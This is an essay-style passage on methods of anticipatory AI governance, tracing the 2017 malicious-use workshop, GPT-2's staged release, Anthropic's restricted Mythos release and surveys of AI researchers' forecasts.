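# Expert elicitation, scenario planning and formal modelling in anticipatory AI governance

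## What anticipatory governance is and what the three methods do

Anticipatory governance means preparing for several possible paths of a technology while there is still time to influence it. The idea developed in work on nanotechnology in the 2000s. Researchers and governments have since applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), where officials have to set rules for systems whose uses nobody can list in advance. It draws heavily on three families of methods. Expert elicitation collects comparable judgements from specialists. Scenario planning builds a small set of contrasting futures and tests decisions against each. Formal modelling works out, in mathematics or code, what a set of stated assumptions implies. In *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University, Brundage (2019) tried all three on AI and asked whether they made its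 governance more anticipatory and the people involved more aware of their assumptions.

### The dilemma of control

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can steer it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before regulators began to make them cleaner, and by then whole industries had an interest in leaving them as they were.

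Put that baldly, the dilemma would make control impossible, and the historical record is better than that. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, recasts it as a tension between knowledge of a risk and the capacity to act on it, then goes through some decades of environmental and safety regulation to see where the tension eased. Regulators coped well when a new technology did harm by a familiar route, such as a known pollutant from a new process. They also coped with civil aviation and, the article argues, with nuclear power. Nobody could fully calculate those risks, but a limited number of competent operators could build precaution into equipment and training. And they coped when the danger came from research itself, as with the first recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, because scientists could pause the work while experts assessed it. (The article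 concedes that this last group may just have been lucky.)

AI is one of the hard cases. The article lists it with cloning, nanotechnology and climate engineering as a weakly defined technology, where one name covers many different activities. A rule based on the name tends to cover too much or too little, and small technical changes can take a product outside it. Much of the harm also depends on how people later choose to use a general capability, which nobody knows early on.

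Genus and Stirling, who complain that later writers cite Collingridge's dilemma and skip the rest of his argument, list the remedies he proposed. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, rather than simply forecast harder, and to prefer options with low fixed costs when the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown. He also advised them to favour decisions whose errors people can find and correct quickly, a quality he called corrigibility, and to be wary of dogmatic experts. In AI, withholding a model is easier to reverse than publishing its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a developer can release a withheld model later but cannot get published weights back.

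### Several futures instead of one forecast

*Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (Guston, 2014) defines the term as a capacity, spread broadly through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Its three parts are foresight, public engagement and integration, which has included placing social scientists in laboratories. Guston also chaired the committee for Brundage's doctoral dissertation, which builds directly on this work.

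Foresight here means setting out several plausible futures, rather than forecasting a date or a probability, so that others can hedge against one, try to prevent another and work towards a third. Foresight is only one part of governing. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) applies to AI a framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) with five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. Expert elicitation, scenario planning and formal modelling belong mostly to strategic intelligence, so a government could do all three well and still have no regulator able to act on the results.

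Considering several futures makes most sense under deep uncertainty, when people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. Past claims give a motor insurer a fair idea of how many drivers will crash, but no comparable record exists for the social effects of AI. Brundage reports that researchers' answers in one survey ranged from near certainty of very bad effects to certainty of very good ones. Averaging those answers would produce a view that few respondents at either end hold. Analysts therefore often look for a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across many futures though it may be best in none.

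Brundage set his work inside a wider framework, responsible research and innovation (RRI), which the European Union adopted in its research funding. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten gave it an influential form in 2013, with four dimensions:

- Anticipation is the deliberate exploration of diverse futures, social as well as technical.
- Inclusion brings the views and interests of a wide range of people into decisions about research.
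- Reflexivity is awareness of one's own assumptions about a technology and readiness to revise them.
- Responsiveness means doing something differently as a result, which takes more than a thoughtful conversation in the pub after a conference.

Reflexivity is the least familiar of these, and a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues illustrates the need for it. They asked AI researchers how long various developments would take. The answers differed widely, yet the researchers tended to believe that their colleagues shared their own timelines. Any particular timeline could still have been right, but many researchers did not know their view was contested, and people who think others agree with them have little reason to ask where their view came from. Brundage suggests that people in the field seldom discussed such assumptions openly and that many were busy with their next paper. Genus and Stirling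 treat reflexivity as a capability that many people exercise together and in public. On that view, private reflection is not enough, and publishing the spread of opinion does more good than urging each researcher to be humble.

### The same decision under each method

Suppose a company has trained a model that writes fluent, persuasive text and must decide whether to publish the model or restrict access to it. The case and its numbers are invented, but they are enough to show how the methods differ.

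Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for drawing comparable judgements, often probabilities, from specialists where data are lacking. The company might ask fifteen people who study fraud, propaganda and machine learning how likely it is that someone will run a large deception campaign with the model within a year of publication, and how many months will pass before another developer publishes an equivalent. Each person gives a range, reads the others' reasons and answers again. The fraud specialists may give much lower estimates than the machine-learning researchers on the first question, because they know how cheaply criminals already hire human writers. Elicitation shares this existing knowledge with people who lacked it.

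An ordinary survey is a limited version of this procedure. Respondents never hear each other's reasons, and they may picture the subject so differently that their numbers can't be compared. Even the full procedure requires that suitable experts exist, a condition Brundage takes from the policy scholar Granger Morgan. Fifteen people can give careful probabilities about something none of them understands, and the resulting table will look the same as one produced by people who do understand it.

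Modern scenario planning goes back to Pierre Wack's work at Royal Dutch Shell. Its advocates credit it with keeping Shell from paralysis in the oil crisis of the 1970s. Participants look for critical uncertainties, which are factors that are both important to the future and hard to predict. They often combine two of these, each with two possible outcomes, to get four futures. For the release decision, they might combine how quickly rivals catch up with how well online platforms can detect machine-written text. They then stress-test a policy by asking how it would fare in each future. A few months of restriction would give real protection if rivals are slow and detection is improving, but almost none if rivals are fast and detection does not work. In the second case, the company might do better to put its effort into warning the public.

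During that discussion, a participant may notice that "restrict" has been covering two policies, keeping the model from everybody and keeping it from the general public while outside researchers use it to build detectors. The distinction changes the choice, and perhaps no participant had thought of it beforehand. Brundage says that elicitation is good at extracting what experts already half know, while scenario planning can create knowledge about dimensions of the future that few people had analysed. Like most of the scenario literature, he also stresses that the exercise should serve a particular decision and that the process often matters more than the finished stories.

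A formal model is a set of explicit assumptions, in mathematics or code, from which an analyst calculates consequences. A very small one will do here. Say that the published model would do harm worth *h* per month and good worth *b* per month. Restriction holds back both for *T* months, until a rival publishes an equivalent. Defenders use the delay to prepare, and so cut the harm by a fraction *r* over the *L* months that follow. Compared with immediate publication, restriction is then worth

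*T*(*h* − *b*) + *rhL*.

If *h* = 2, *b* = 3, *T* = 6, *L* = 24 and *r* = 0.25, the first term is −6, because the company has withheld more good than harm. The second term is +12, so restriction is better by 6. If *r* is zero, meaning that nobody prepares, restriction is worse by 6. Two executives could therefore agree about every harm and benefit of the model and still disagree about whether to release it, because one of them has assumed, without saying so, that somebody will use the time to prepare.

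The formula also contains a mistake, and exposing such mistakes is one purpose of modelling. When *T* is zero, the formula still gives restriction a benefit of 12, which implies that defenders need no time to prepare. So *r* has to depend on *T*, and the modeller must specify how much preparation defenders can do in a month of delay. The verbal argument left this unspecified. Real models are larger, and a computer can run them over thousands of combinations of values. Brundage describes a division of labour in which people propose causes and plausible ranges and the computer works out the consequences. This does not protect against a badly structured model. The toy model above ignores the possibility that publication by one company prompts others to publish too, and no amount of computation would reveal that omission.

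### Why these methods for AI

Part of Brundage's case rests on criteria from Angela Wilkinson and Rafael Ramirez, who write on scenario planning and recommend it for problems marked by turbulence, uncertainty, novelty and ambiguity. AI met these criteria because it was changing fast, experts disagreed about its direction, it was new or at least seemed so, and people could not settle what counted as AI. But these conditions support scenario planning much better than they support expert elicitation or formal modelling, because unsettled terms and scarce data make probabilities hard to elicit and equations even harder to write.

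His other, more important argument from the nature of AI is that it is a general purpose technology. Economists use this term for the few inventions, such as writing, electricity and computers, that find uses across the whole economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. One historical study that he draws on counted only about two dozen. He admits that AI fits one of that study's criteria uneasily, since such a technology should have a distinct technical core and AI is a bundle of methods. But he thinks the fit is good enough to draw consequences from. Nobody can foresee all the uses of a general technology, so any list of risks will be incomplete. Yet many uses depend on a few underlying capabilities. Progress in computer vision improves surveillance, medical imaging and the sorting of holiday photographs, so someone who anticipates that progress can partly anticipate developments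 in all three. Generality also raises the stakes of publication, because a developer who releases one system releases its good and bad uses together.

Brundage argued that AI lacked the shared tools that analysts of energy and climate policy had spent decades building. The United States Energy Information Administration gathers data on prices and volumes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) elicits expert views, synthesises them and presents the remaining uncertainty openly. Researchers reuse and criticise one another's scenarios. People still disagree bitterly about energy, but they can identify which assumption they disagree on. Writers on the future of AI mostly began from scratch, and in 2019 Brundage found nothing close to an IPCC for the field. That has changed somewhat. Perset and colleagues describe an OECD monitor of AI incidents and a standing expert group on AI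 futures, and governments have backed international scientific reports on AI.

Disciplined analysis has not stopped climate change, and Brundage claimed only that it might be necessary for governing AI well. Regular, shared, quantitative forecasting also helped lock energy systems into one path, a lesson he did not draw. Collingridge described what he called a hedging circle, in which planners assumed generous growth in demand, just in case, and built large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, demand rose, and the forecast seemed sound. As Genus and Stirling retell it, the circle made more centralised generation look safer than efficiency or smaller plants.

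To show what can go wrong without such analysis, Brundage listed developments that the field had failed to foresee. The best example is deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. *AI: The Next 25 Years*, a 2005 collection marking the 25th anniversary of the main American AI association, mentioned neural networks only once, in passing, as one machine-learning tool among many. Within about a decade, deep learning had taken over so much of the field that journalists sometimes mistook it for the whole of AI. Brundage also listed China's rise in AI, which writers on governance had largely ignored until a few years before, and the spread of fake videos with swapped faces. He faulted people for not treating these developments as plausible, and so not hedging against them, rather than for failing to predict them in detail.

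These are real failures, but it is less clear that the three methods would have prevented them. In 2005, only a small group believed in neural networks, and it was largely funded by a Canadian research institute and received little attention. An elicitation that year among the field's most prominent figures would probably have overlooked neural networks, as the anniversary volume did, even though it would have produced probabilities. A scenario workshop might have done better if the organisers had invited a dissenter, since the results depend heavily on who takes part.

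### Who gets to anticipate

The main objection to anticipatory governance also concerns who takes part. Experts and their sponsors choose the question, the uncertainties worth discussing and the variables in the model. In the release example, somebody has to set the harm, *h*, and the benefit, *b*. If the company and its fifteen specialists do it, neither the pensioner whom a fraudster will target nor the immigrant who would use the model to write to a landlord has a say in those values. Collingridge thought that technical experts tend towards optimism and serve the large organisations that commission them. In an editorial for *Science & Technology Studies*, Aykut and colleagues argue more broadly that experts reduce the future's openness by turning it into an object of study, and may narrow what people think is politically possible.

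Brundage warned that if only a small group took up his methods, groupthink and elitism would follow, and the benefits would go to the users, as they had when oil companies first planned with scenarios. He defended starting with experts on practical grounds. He estimated that only some thousands of researchers and hundreds of policy analysts worked on AI, and argued that the wider public knew little about it and that better thinking among these experts could matter quickly. He called public engagement valuable but left it outside the scope of his experiments, and he ended by recommending that AI governance become far more democratic.

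That is a reasonable justification for the order of work in one dissertation, but it does not adequately answer the objection, partly because of an example he himself praises. NASA had helped to bring together a representative sample of lay people to discuss what it should do about asteroids. The public presumably knew no more about asteroids than about AI, but the organisers were able to plan for that. Participants learned the basics, explored scenarios and put questions to experts, whose replies came back as anonymous text so that status and manner would not sway anyone.

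The other difficulty is timing. The case for anticipation rests on Collingridge's observation that a technology is easier to control early in its development than later. If experts work alone at first and the public joins only once the methods have matured, the important commitments will already be hard to change. For his reply to work, Brundage would need to explain when the public joins and what it could still change, and he does not.

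An exercise can be well run and well attended yet have no effect on governance. Evaluating one therefore involves asking why its organisers chose that method, whether it suited the problem, what they produced, who used the result and for which decision, and whether any participant's assumptions changed. The last question is the hardest to answer. Participants readily call workshops useful, and Brundage assessed the value of exercises he had helped to organise. Showing that a belief changed requires a record of what participants thought beforehand.

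## The 2017 workshop on malicious uses of AI and the release of GPT-2

Few expert elicitations can be traced as clearly to a later decision as the workshop held in Oxford in February 2017, where about three dozen specialists discussed how people might deliberately misuse AI. Miles Brundage, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, chaired it with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. A widely read report followed in 2018. By 2019 Brundage had moved to OpenAI and was helping to decide how it should release the language model GPT-2.

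### From a poll to a report

In 2016 Brundage and his colleagues informally asked experts which of several topics, including cybersecurity and international co-operation, deserved a workshop. The experts favoured misuse of AI because they thought it important, because cybersecurity covered only part of it, and because they knew of little useful writing on the whole subject. Brundage and Avin then drafted a list of possible misuses and collected comments from prospective participants and others. This helped them discard implausible risks early, though it also meant that participants already had the organisers' list in mind when they arrived.

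When a first choice could not attend, the organisers found a replacement through their contacts, a method known as snowball recruitment. Eleven of the 36 people on the final list were from the two chairs' institutes. Others came from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft, civil liberties and security organisations, and several universities.

The workshop let specialists from fields that seldom met combine what they knew. A questionnaire would have been cheaper and could have reached hundreds of people, but whoever wrote it would have needed to know what to ask. A counterterrorism specialist may know how an armed group buys a drone, and a machine-learning researcher knows whether free software can make the drone follow a face, but neither can judge the danger alone. Brundage also wanted reactions to detailed near-term possibilities, which people can clarify in conversation, rather than to a loosely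 defined "human-level" AI. One speaker asked at which of the familiar ingredients of AI progress (talent, hardware, data and software) a society worried about misuse could intervene.

The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. On the first day, specialists gave talks on subjects from terrorists' use of drones to automated cybercrime, and small groups then discussed which risks deserved concern. A smaller number of participants returned on the second day to consider remedies. They agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on the suggested countermeasures, judging separately whether each was useful and whether it was tractable, meaning that someone could carry it out.

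Brundage treats usefulness as a question of values and tractability as a question of fact. If the organisers had only asked whether AI researchers should assess the risks of a paper before publishing it, one person might have said no because she values free publication more than the protection the rule would give, and another because he expects researchers to ignore it. Evidence about how biologists handle dangerous papers could change the second person's mind but would do little to change the first's, so it helps to know which objection each person holds. The division isn't clean, though, because a measure's usefulness depends partly on how much misuse it would prevent, which is a question of fact. To separate out values properly, the organisers would have needed a third question, about how much misuse each measure would prevent if everybody adopted it.

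Brundage's account gives no tallies. He reports near-unanimity on some measures and deep controversy over others, and concedes that the exercise fell short of the most rigorous elicitations in other fields. The vote was its most formal step and produced no probabilities. (Numerical estimates of misuse risk came later, for biological and cyber attacks.)

On matters of fact, such as whether a given misuse was plausible within five years, he found surprisingly few major disagreements among the experts. He was unsure whether this reflected real knowledge or a shared mood, after several years of rapid progress, in which almost anything seemed possible soon. Recruiting participants through acquaintances would also tend to produce agreement based on a shared mood.

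The sharpest disagreement was over openness. Machine-learning researchers usually publish their findings and often their code, and many regard this as basic to good science. Dozens of outside readers reviewed drafts of the paper. They tolerated speculation about misuse but were much more sceptical of proposals that might change publication norms. The lead authors adjusted how they presented those proposals and accepted that some controversy would remain. Some workshop participants also thought that the biggest threat from AI was the concentration of power in the organisations that controlled it. The paper mentions this view only briefly, in an appendix, because the organisers had limited the subject to direct, deliberate misuse.

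### What the report recommended

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) came out on 20 February 2018, a year after the workshop. It had 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to Cussins (2018) in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*. The report covered only deliberate attacks, and only technology that already existed at least as a demonstration or might plausibly exist within five years. It left out accidents, unemployment and arms races.

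"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" focuses largely on the labour that attacks require. An ordinary phishing email goes to thousands of people and fools very few of them. Spear phishing, in which an attacker studies one victim and poses as a friend or colleague, works far better but takes hours of skilled work. If software does the research and the writing, the attacker no longer has to choose between quality and quantity, and can target people who were previously not worth the trouble, including those whose language the attacker doesn't speak. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had already built a system that wrote tailored tweets and got many recipients to click on a link.

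The four main recommendations are mild. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should consider misuse when they choose projects, and warn the people a foreseeable misuse would affect. The field should borrow good practices from areas such as computer security, including red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The discussion should also include a wider range of people.

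The contested ideas appear later, as questions for research. Developers might assess the risks of a result before publishing it. They might keep a model on their own computers and let customers use it there, so that they could limit the speed of use and cut off abusers. Or they might share the most hazardous capabilities, such as automated hacking, only with organisations that met agreed standards of security and ethics. Brundage and colleagues did not insist on any of these measures, and they warned against citing the risk of misuse as a pretext for secrecy that served commercial competition.

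### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word on 40 gigabytes of web text. It could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists feared misuses, including misleading news, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam or phishing. The company released only a version about a twelfth of the full size. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

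At that point OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, in May the company adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions with time between them to study the effects. A version with 355 million parameters came out that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, selected partners studied the larger versions. For example, researchers at Cornell examined how readily people believed the model's text, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use the model.

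In August, OpenAI reported that 72 percent of one group of readers at Cornell found articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83 percent for genuine *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen among the model's outputs, as a propagandist would. Automatic detectors reached accuracies in the low to mid 90s in percentage terms, but OpenAI thought that a working system might need 99.9 percent or more. If a platform checks a million human-written posts, a detector that misjudges 5 percent of them wrongly flags 50,000, whereas one that misjudges 0.1 percent flags 1,000.

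Many language researchers had reacted badly to the original announcement, complaining that the model was nothing special and that the secrecy was a way to get publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) set out a serious case for release. He estimated that anyone could train an equivalent model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that allowing for mistakes. A government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford this, but many people who might build defences could not. He still thought a couple of months' warning was worth having, and did not reach a verdict.

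The delay lasted longer than he had guessed, partly because others co-operated. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, yet nobody had published a model of the full size. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had adopted similar staged releases. It is less clear that defenders used the time well. OpenAI published samples of the models' output to help people build detectors, but in August the detectors still fell far short of OpenAI's own standard, and it released the full model three months later.

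### How strong the link is

The best evidence that the workshop influenced GPT-2's release is that some of the same people were involved in both. Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, three of the announcement's seven authors, had attended the workshop and co-written its report. Two other workshop participants, Allan Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, commented on drafts of the announcement. The day after it appeared, Howard wrote that the report's lead author had been "heavily involved in the decision around the model release". OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) had also presented the report as partly OpenAI's own work.

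OpenAI weighed misuse before publishing GPT-2 and shared the larger versions with chosen partners, much as the report had suggested. Releasing progressively larger versions was a separate idea that OpenAI adopted only after its first announcement.

None of this shows that OpenAI would have acted differently without the workshop. Clark and Amodei already worked there in 2017 and cared enough about misuse to take part. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI stated that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing, but the charter came out shortly after the report, so it is hardly independent evidence. Face-swapped videos had also put synthetic media in the news by then. The fullest account of the connection comes from Brundage, who organised the workshop and took part in the decision.

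The workshop probably gave a small group of people a shared vocabulary and a set of options, and some of those people later had the authority to use both. This influence depended on who had taken part and where they went to work. If outsiders had written a report with the same contents, it might well have had no effect on OpenAI.

### The five-year expectations and the record to 2026

The five-year period covered by the report ended in February 2023, about three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The report's accuracy is hard to judge because it gave no probabilities. It described its scenarios as plausible but said that some might prove impossible within five years and that people were likely to invent other misuses, so hardly any outcome could have refuted it. It is fairer to judge the report by whether it directed attention to the right risks.

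The predictions about cybercrime in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* mostly came true, though some did so sooner than others. Language models now write fluent, personal messages in many languages at very little cost, and criminals use them for phishing and fraud, much as the report implied when it argued that AI would reduce the human labour attacks require. It is hard to measure how much crime language models have added, because a fraudulent email does not reveal what wrote it, a difficulty the report had noted.

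Automated hacking took longer. In one of the report's scenarios, neural networks speed up the search for software flaws, and large companies use them to secure their own systems. A year or two later, a criminal gang uses the same methods to infect hundreds of millions of devices, mostly older phones, laptops and household gadgets. The first half of this scenario had happened by April 2026. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reported that one AI model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

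Forgery has also improved roughly as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted. The 2018 report judged that the technology for authenticating recordings was still ahead of the technology for faking them, but might not stay ahead. Fraudsters have since used cloned voices against families and companies. Fake clips of politicians circulate during elections, although it is much less clear that they have decided one.

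The physical scenarios have proved the least accurate. In the most vivid of them, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry in Berlin, recognises the finance minister and explodes. Such attacks by private individuals have not become common. One possible reason, noted in the report, is that an attacker needs explosives as well as a robot, and rich countries control explosives fairly well. Drones did become a major weapon, above all in Ukraine, but they are used mainly by armies. The report's broader prediction, that robotic attacks would be cheap and defences against them expensive, has been more accurate for war than for crime.

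*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* most clearly failed to anticipate sexual abuse. Late in 2017, when the report was nearly finished, a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in, and others soon did the same to people who were not famous. A passage on these "deepfakes" was added to the report, but it treated them mainly as an early sign that people would stop trusting video, and noted that the forums had clearly labelled the videos as fictitious. Brundage later acknowledged that the workshop had not considered uses such as "revenge porn".

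A label does not undo the harm, because such a video can humiliate the woman whose face it shows even if nobody believes it is real. The report's division into digital, physical and political security had no obvious place for that injury. The list of participants included no police force or organisation for victims of abuse. An expert from one of these could have told the others what abusive men already did with ordinary photographs, without needing to foresee the algorithm. OpenAI drew on a wider group for GPT-2, including specialists in online abuse, disinformation and bias.

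### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic, which Amodei now leads, faced a choice like the one over GPT-2. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the companies that received access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could test the model on their own products first. The website mythos.one also mentions more than 40 other organisations and $100 million in credits for using the model.

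OpenAI had released a weak version of GPT-2 to everybody and held back the strong one. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its strong model, to a few organisations and only documentation to the public. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model and announced no plans for a commercial release. This is close to the report's proposal for selective sharing, which used automated hacking as its leading example. But computer security researchers had long warned software makers about flaws before publishing them, so Anthropic could have taken the idea from them instead.

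The case for delay was stronger this time because Anthropic could point to specific vulnerabilities, whereas the danger from GPT-2 was largely conjecture in February 2019.

Defenders could also use the time to repair specific flaws. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines, but there is no equivalent fix for readers who are easily deceived. In the formula for the invented release decision, *r*, the share of harm that preparation prevents, is therefore likely to be much larger for Mythos than for GPT-2. Brundage and colleagues had predicted in 2018 that protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking.

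Restricted access can fail. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Anthropic ended the first stage voluntarily after about two months. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that pass high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Trusted partners can use a companion model, Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Access now depends on who the user is and what they ask, whereas anyone who downloaded the full GPT-2 could use it however they liked.

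The worry about concentrated power, which the 2017 organisers set aside, applies more strongly to this arrangement than it did to GPT-2. Several groups replicated GPT-2 within months, but a small hospital cannot build its own Mythos. Its safety depends on which partners Anthropic chose and on whether their fixes reach the hospital's old computers.

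## Surveys and forecasting panels of AI experts

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and her colleagues surveyed large numbers of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Unlike the Oxford workshop of 2017, the surveys produced probabilities, which were collected by questionnaire with no discussion among the respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has tried two methods that require more work from fewer people. One was a tournament in 2022, in which 169 participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The other is a panel that has answered regular surveys since 2025.

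### Three ways to ask

The Grace surveys go to people who have recently published at the main machine-learning conferences. In 2016 the team contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences and 352 replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In autumn 2023 it contacted authors from six publication venues and about 15 percent replied, giving 2,778 responses. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) said they believed this was the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The abstract of the journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), published two years after the fieldwork, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. People with strong views about AI's future may still have been more likely to answer.

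Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each milestone. The team fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves, so the combined forecast for 2040 is the mean of everyone's fitted probability for that year. The best-known milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to judge whether such machines would be feasible, even if nobody used them.

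In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 10 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The 50 percent date had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but it came forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Those two surveys were fourteen months apart, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between them. The median respondent also gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad, for example human extinction.

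FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters (people whose past forecasts had been unusually accurate) and 80 specialists in AI and other possible sources of catastrophe. They first made forecasts alone, then debated in teams and revised their forecasts. FRI paid for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. It could not check forecasts for 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so on the long-range questions participants also predicted how others would answer.

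Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023 that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI specialist put it at 3 percent. The groups still differed about eightfold after months of paid argument, which had barely narrowed the gap. Each had heard the other's case at length, so the disagreement probably came from something more basic than missing facts.

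The panel, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), targets specialists whom policymakers would be likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts in the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Another 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. FRI found the experts through citation counts, conference papers, AI companies and think tanks, and let them recommend others. Because FRI surveys the same people repeatedly, it can track who has changed their mind, which is mostly impossible with the Grace surveys.

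For each question, panellists see background data and the exact rule FRI will use to settle it. They write down their reasons, and FRI ties part of their reward to accuracy. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey. For most quantities, experts give a central estimate and often a range, and FRI reports the median of the central estimates.

The respondents were not representative of the people invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many worry about catastrophic risks from AI, made up 14 percent of invitees but 28 percent of respondents. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18 percent of invitees but only 8 percent of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invitation list, which barely changed the results.

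The median expert expected that by 2030 people would use generative AI in 18 percent of American working hours, up from about 4 percent in late 2024, and that AI would consume 7 percent of American electricity, up from about 1 percent. Across the questions that allowed a range, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a minister who relies on one adviser, even a candid one, learns of only about half of the uncertainty.

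### How wording moves the answers

In 2023 Grace's team gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. The team gave the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. Both formats describe the same curve of probability over time, but respondents who supplied years put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away.

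That gap is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The change still seems to be real, since even the question format that gave later dates in 2023 produced a shorter forecast than the combined 37 years from 2022. Nobody knows which format is more accurate. Grace and colleagues weight the two formats equally, so the widely quoted "2047" partly reflects that choice.

A change in the description of the milestone has an even larger effect. Some respondents got a question about "full automation of labour", meaning that for every occupation, someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The years in which the combined forecasts reached 50 percent were:

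| Year of survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. The forecast date for machines being able to do every job should therefore be no later than the date for their beating people at every task, but in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may bring the hard parts of the work to mind. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Some people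 may also have considered whether employers would let machines do a job, rather than whether machines could do it.

The first date falls within the working lives of today's students, and the second falls after most of them will have died. Officials planning pensions or retraining would face a different problem under each date, so a government that quoted only one would also be choosing which problem to plan for.

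Members of the public can be even more sensitive to how a question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite work by Karger's team, which asked college graduates about the existential risk from AI in different ways and got estimates that differed by a factor of nearly a million. Those who first saw examples of very unlikely events gave the much lower estimates.

LEAP writes its questions more carefully, but FRI misdescribed the answers to one of them. The first wave described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and FRI reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid version. The pseudonymous blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that panellists had instead been estimating what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23 percent chance,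 that 85 percent of the panel would recognise it if it came, and that 20 percent would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. Her best answer to FRI's question is then 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20, or about 35 percent.

At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did. FRI corrected its report. Karger defended the format because a forecast of the panel's vote in 2030 can be checked, whereas people may still disagree then about whether progress was rapid. He also argued that the error left the report's main findings intact. That seems right for the report as a whole, but people who want to know whether AI will soon transform the world are likely to quote this figure first. titotal suggests first asking experts what they themselves believe, then adding a question that FRI can score.

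### Scores and the tournament's record

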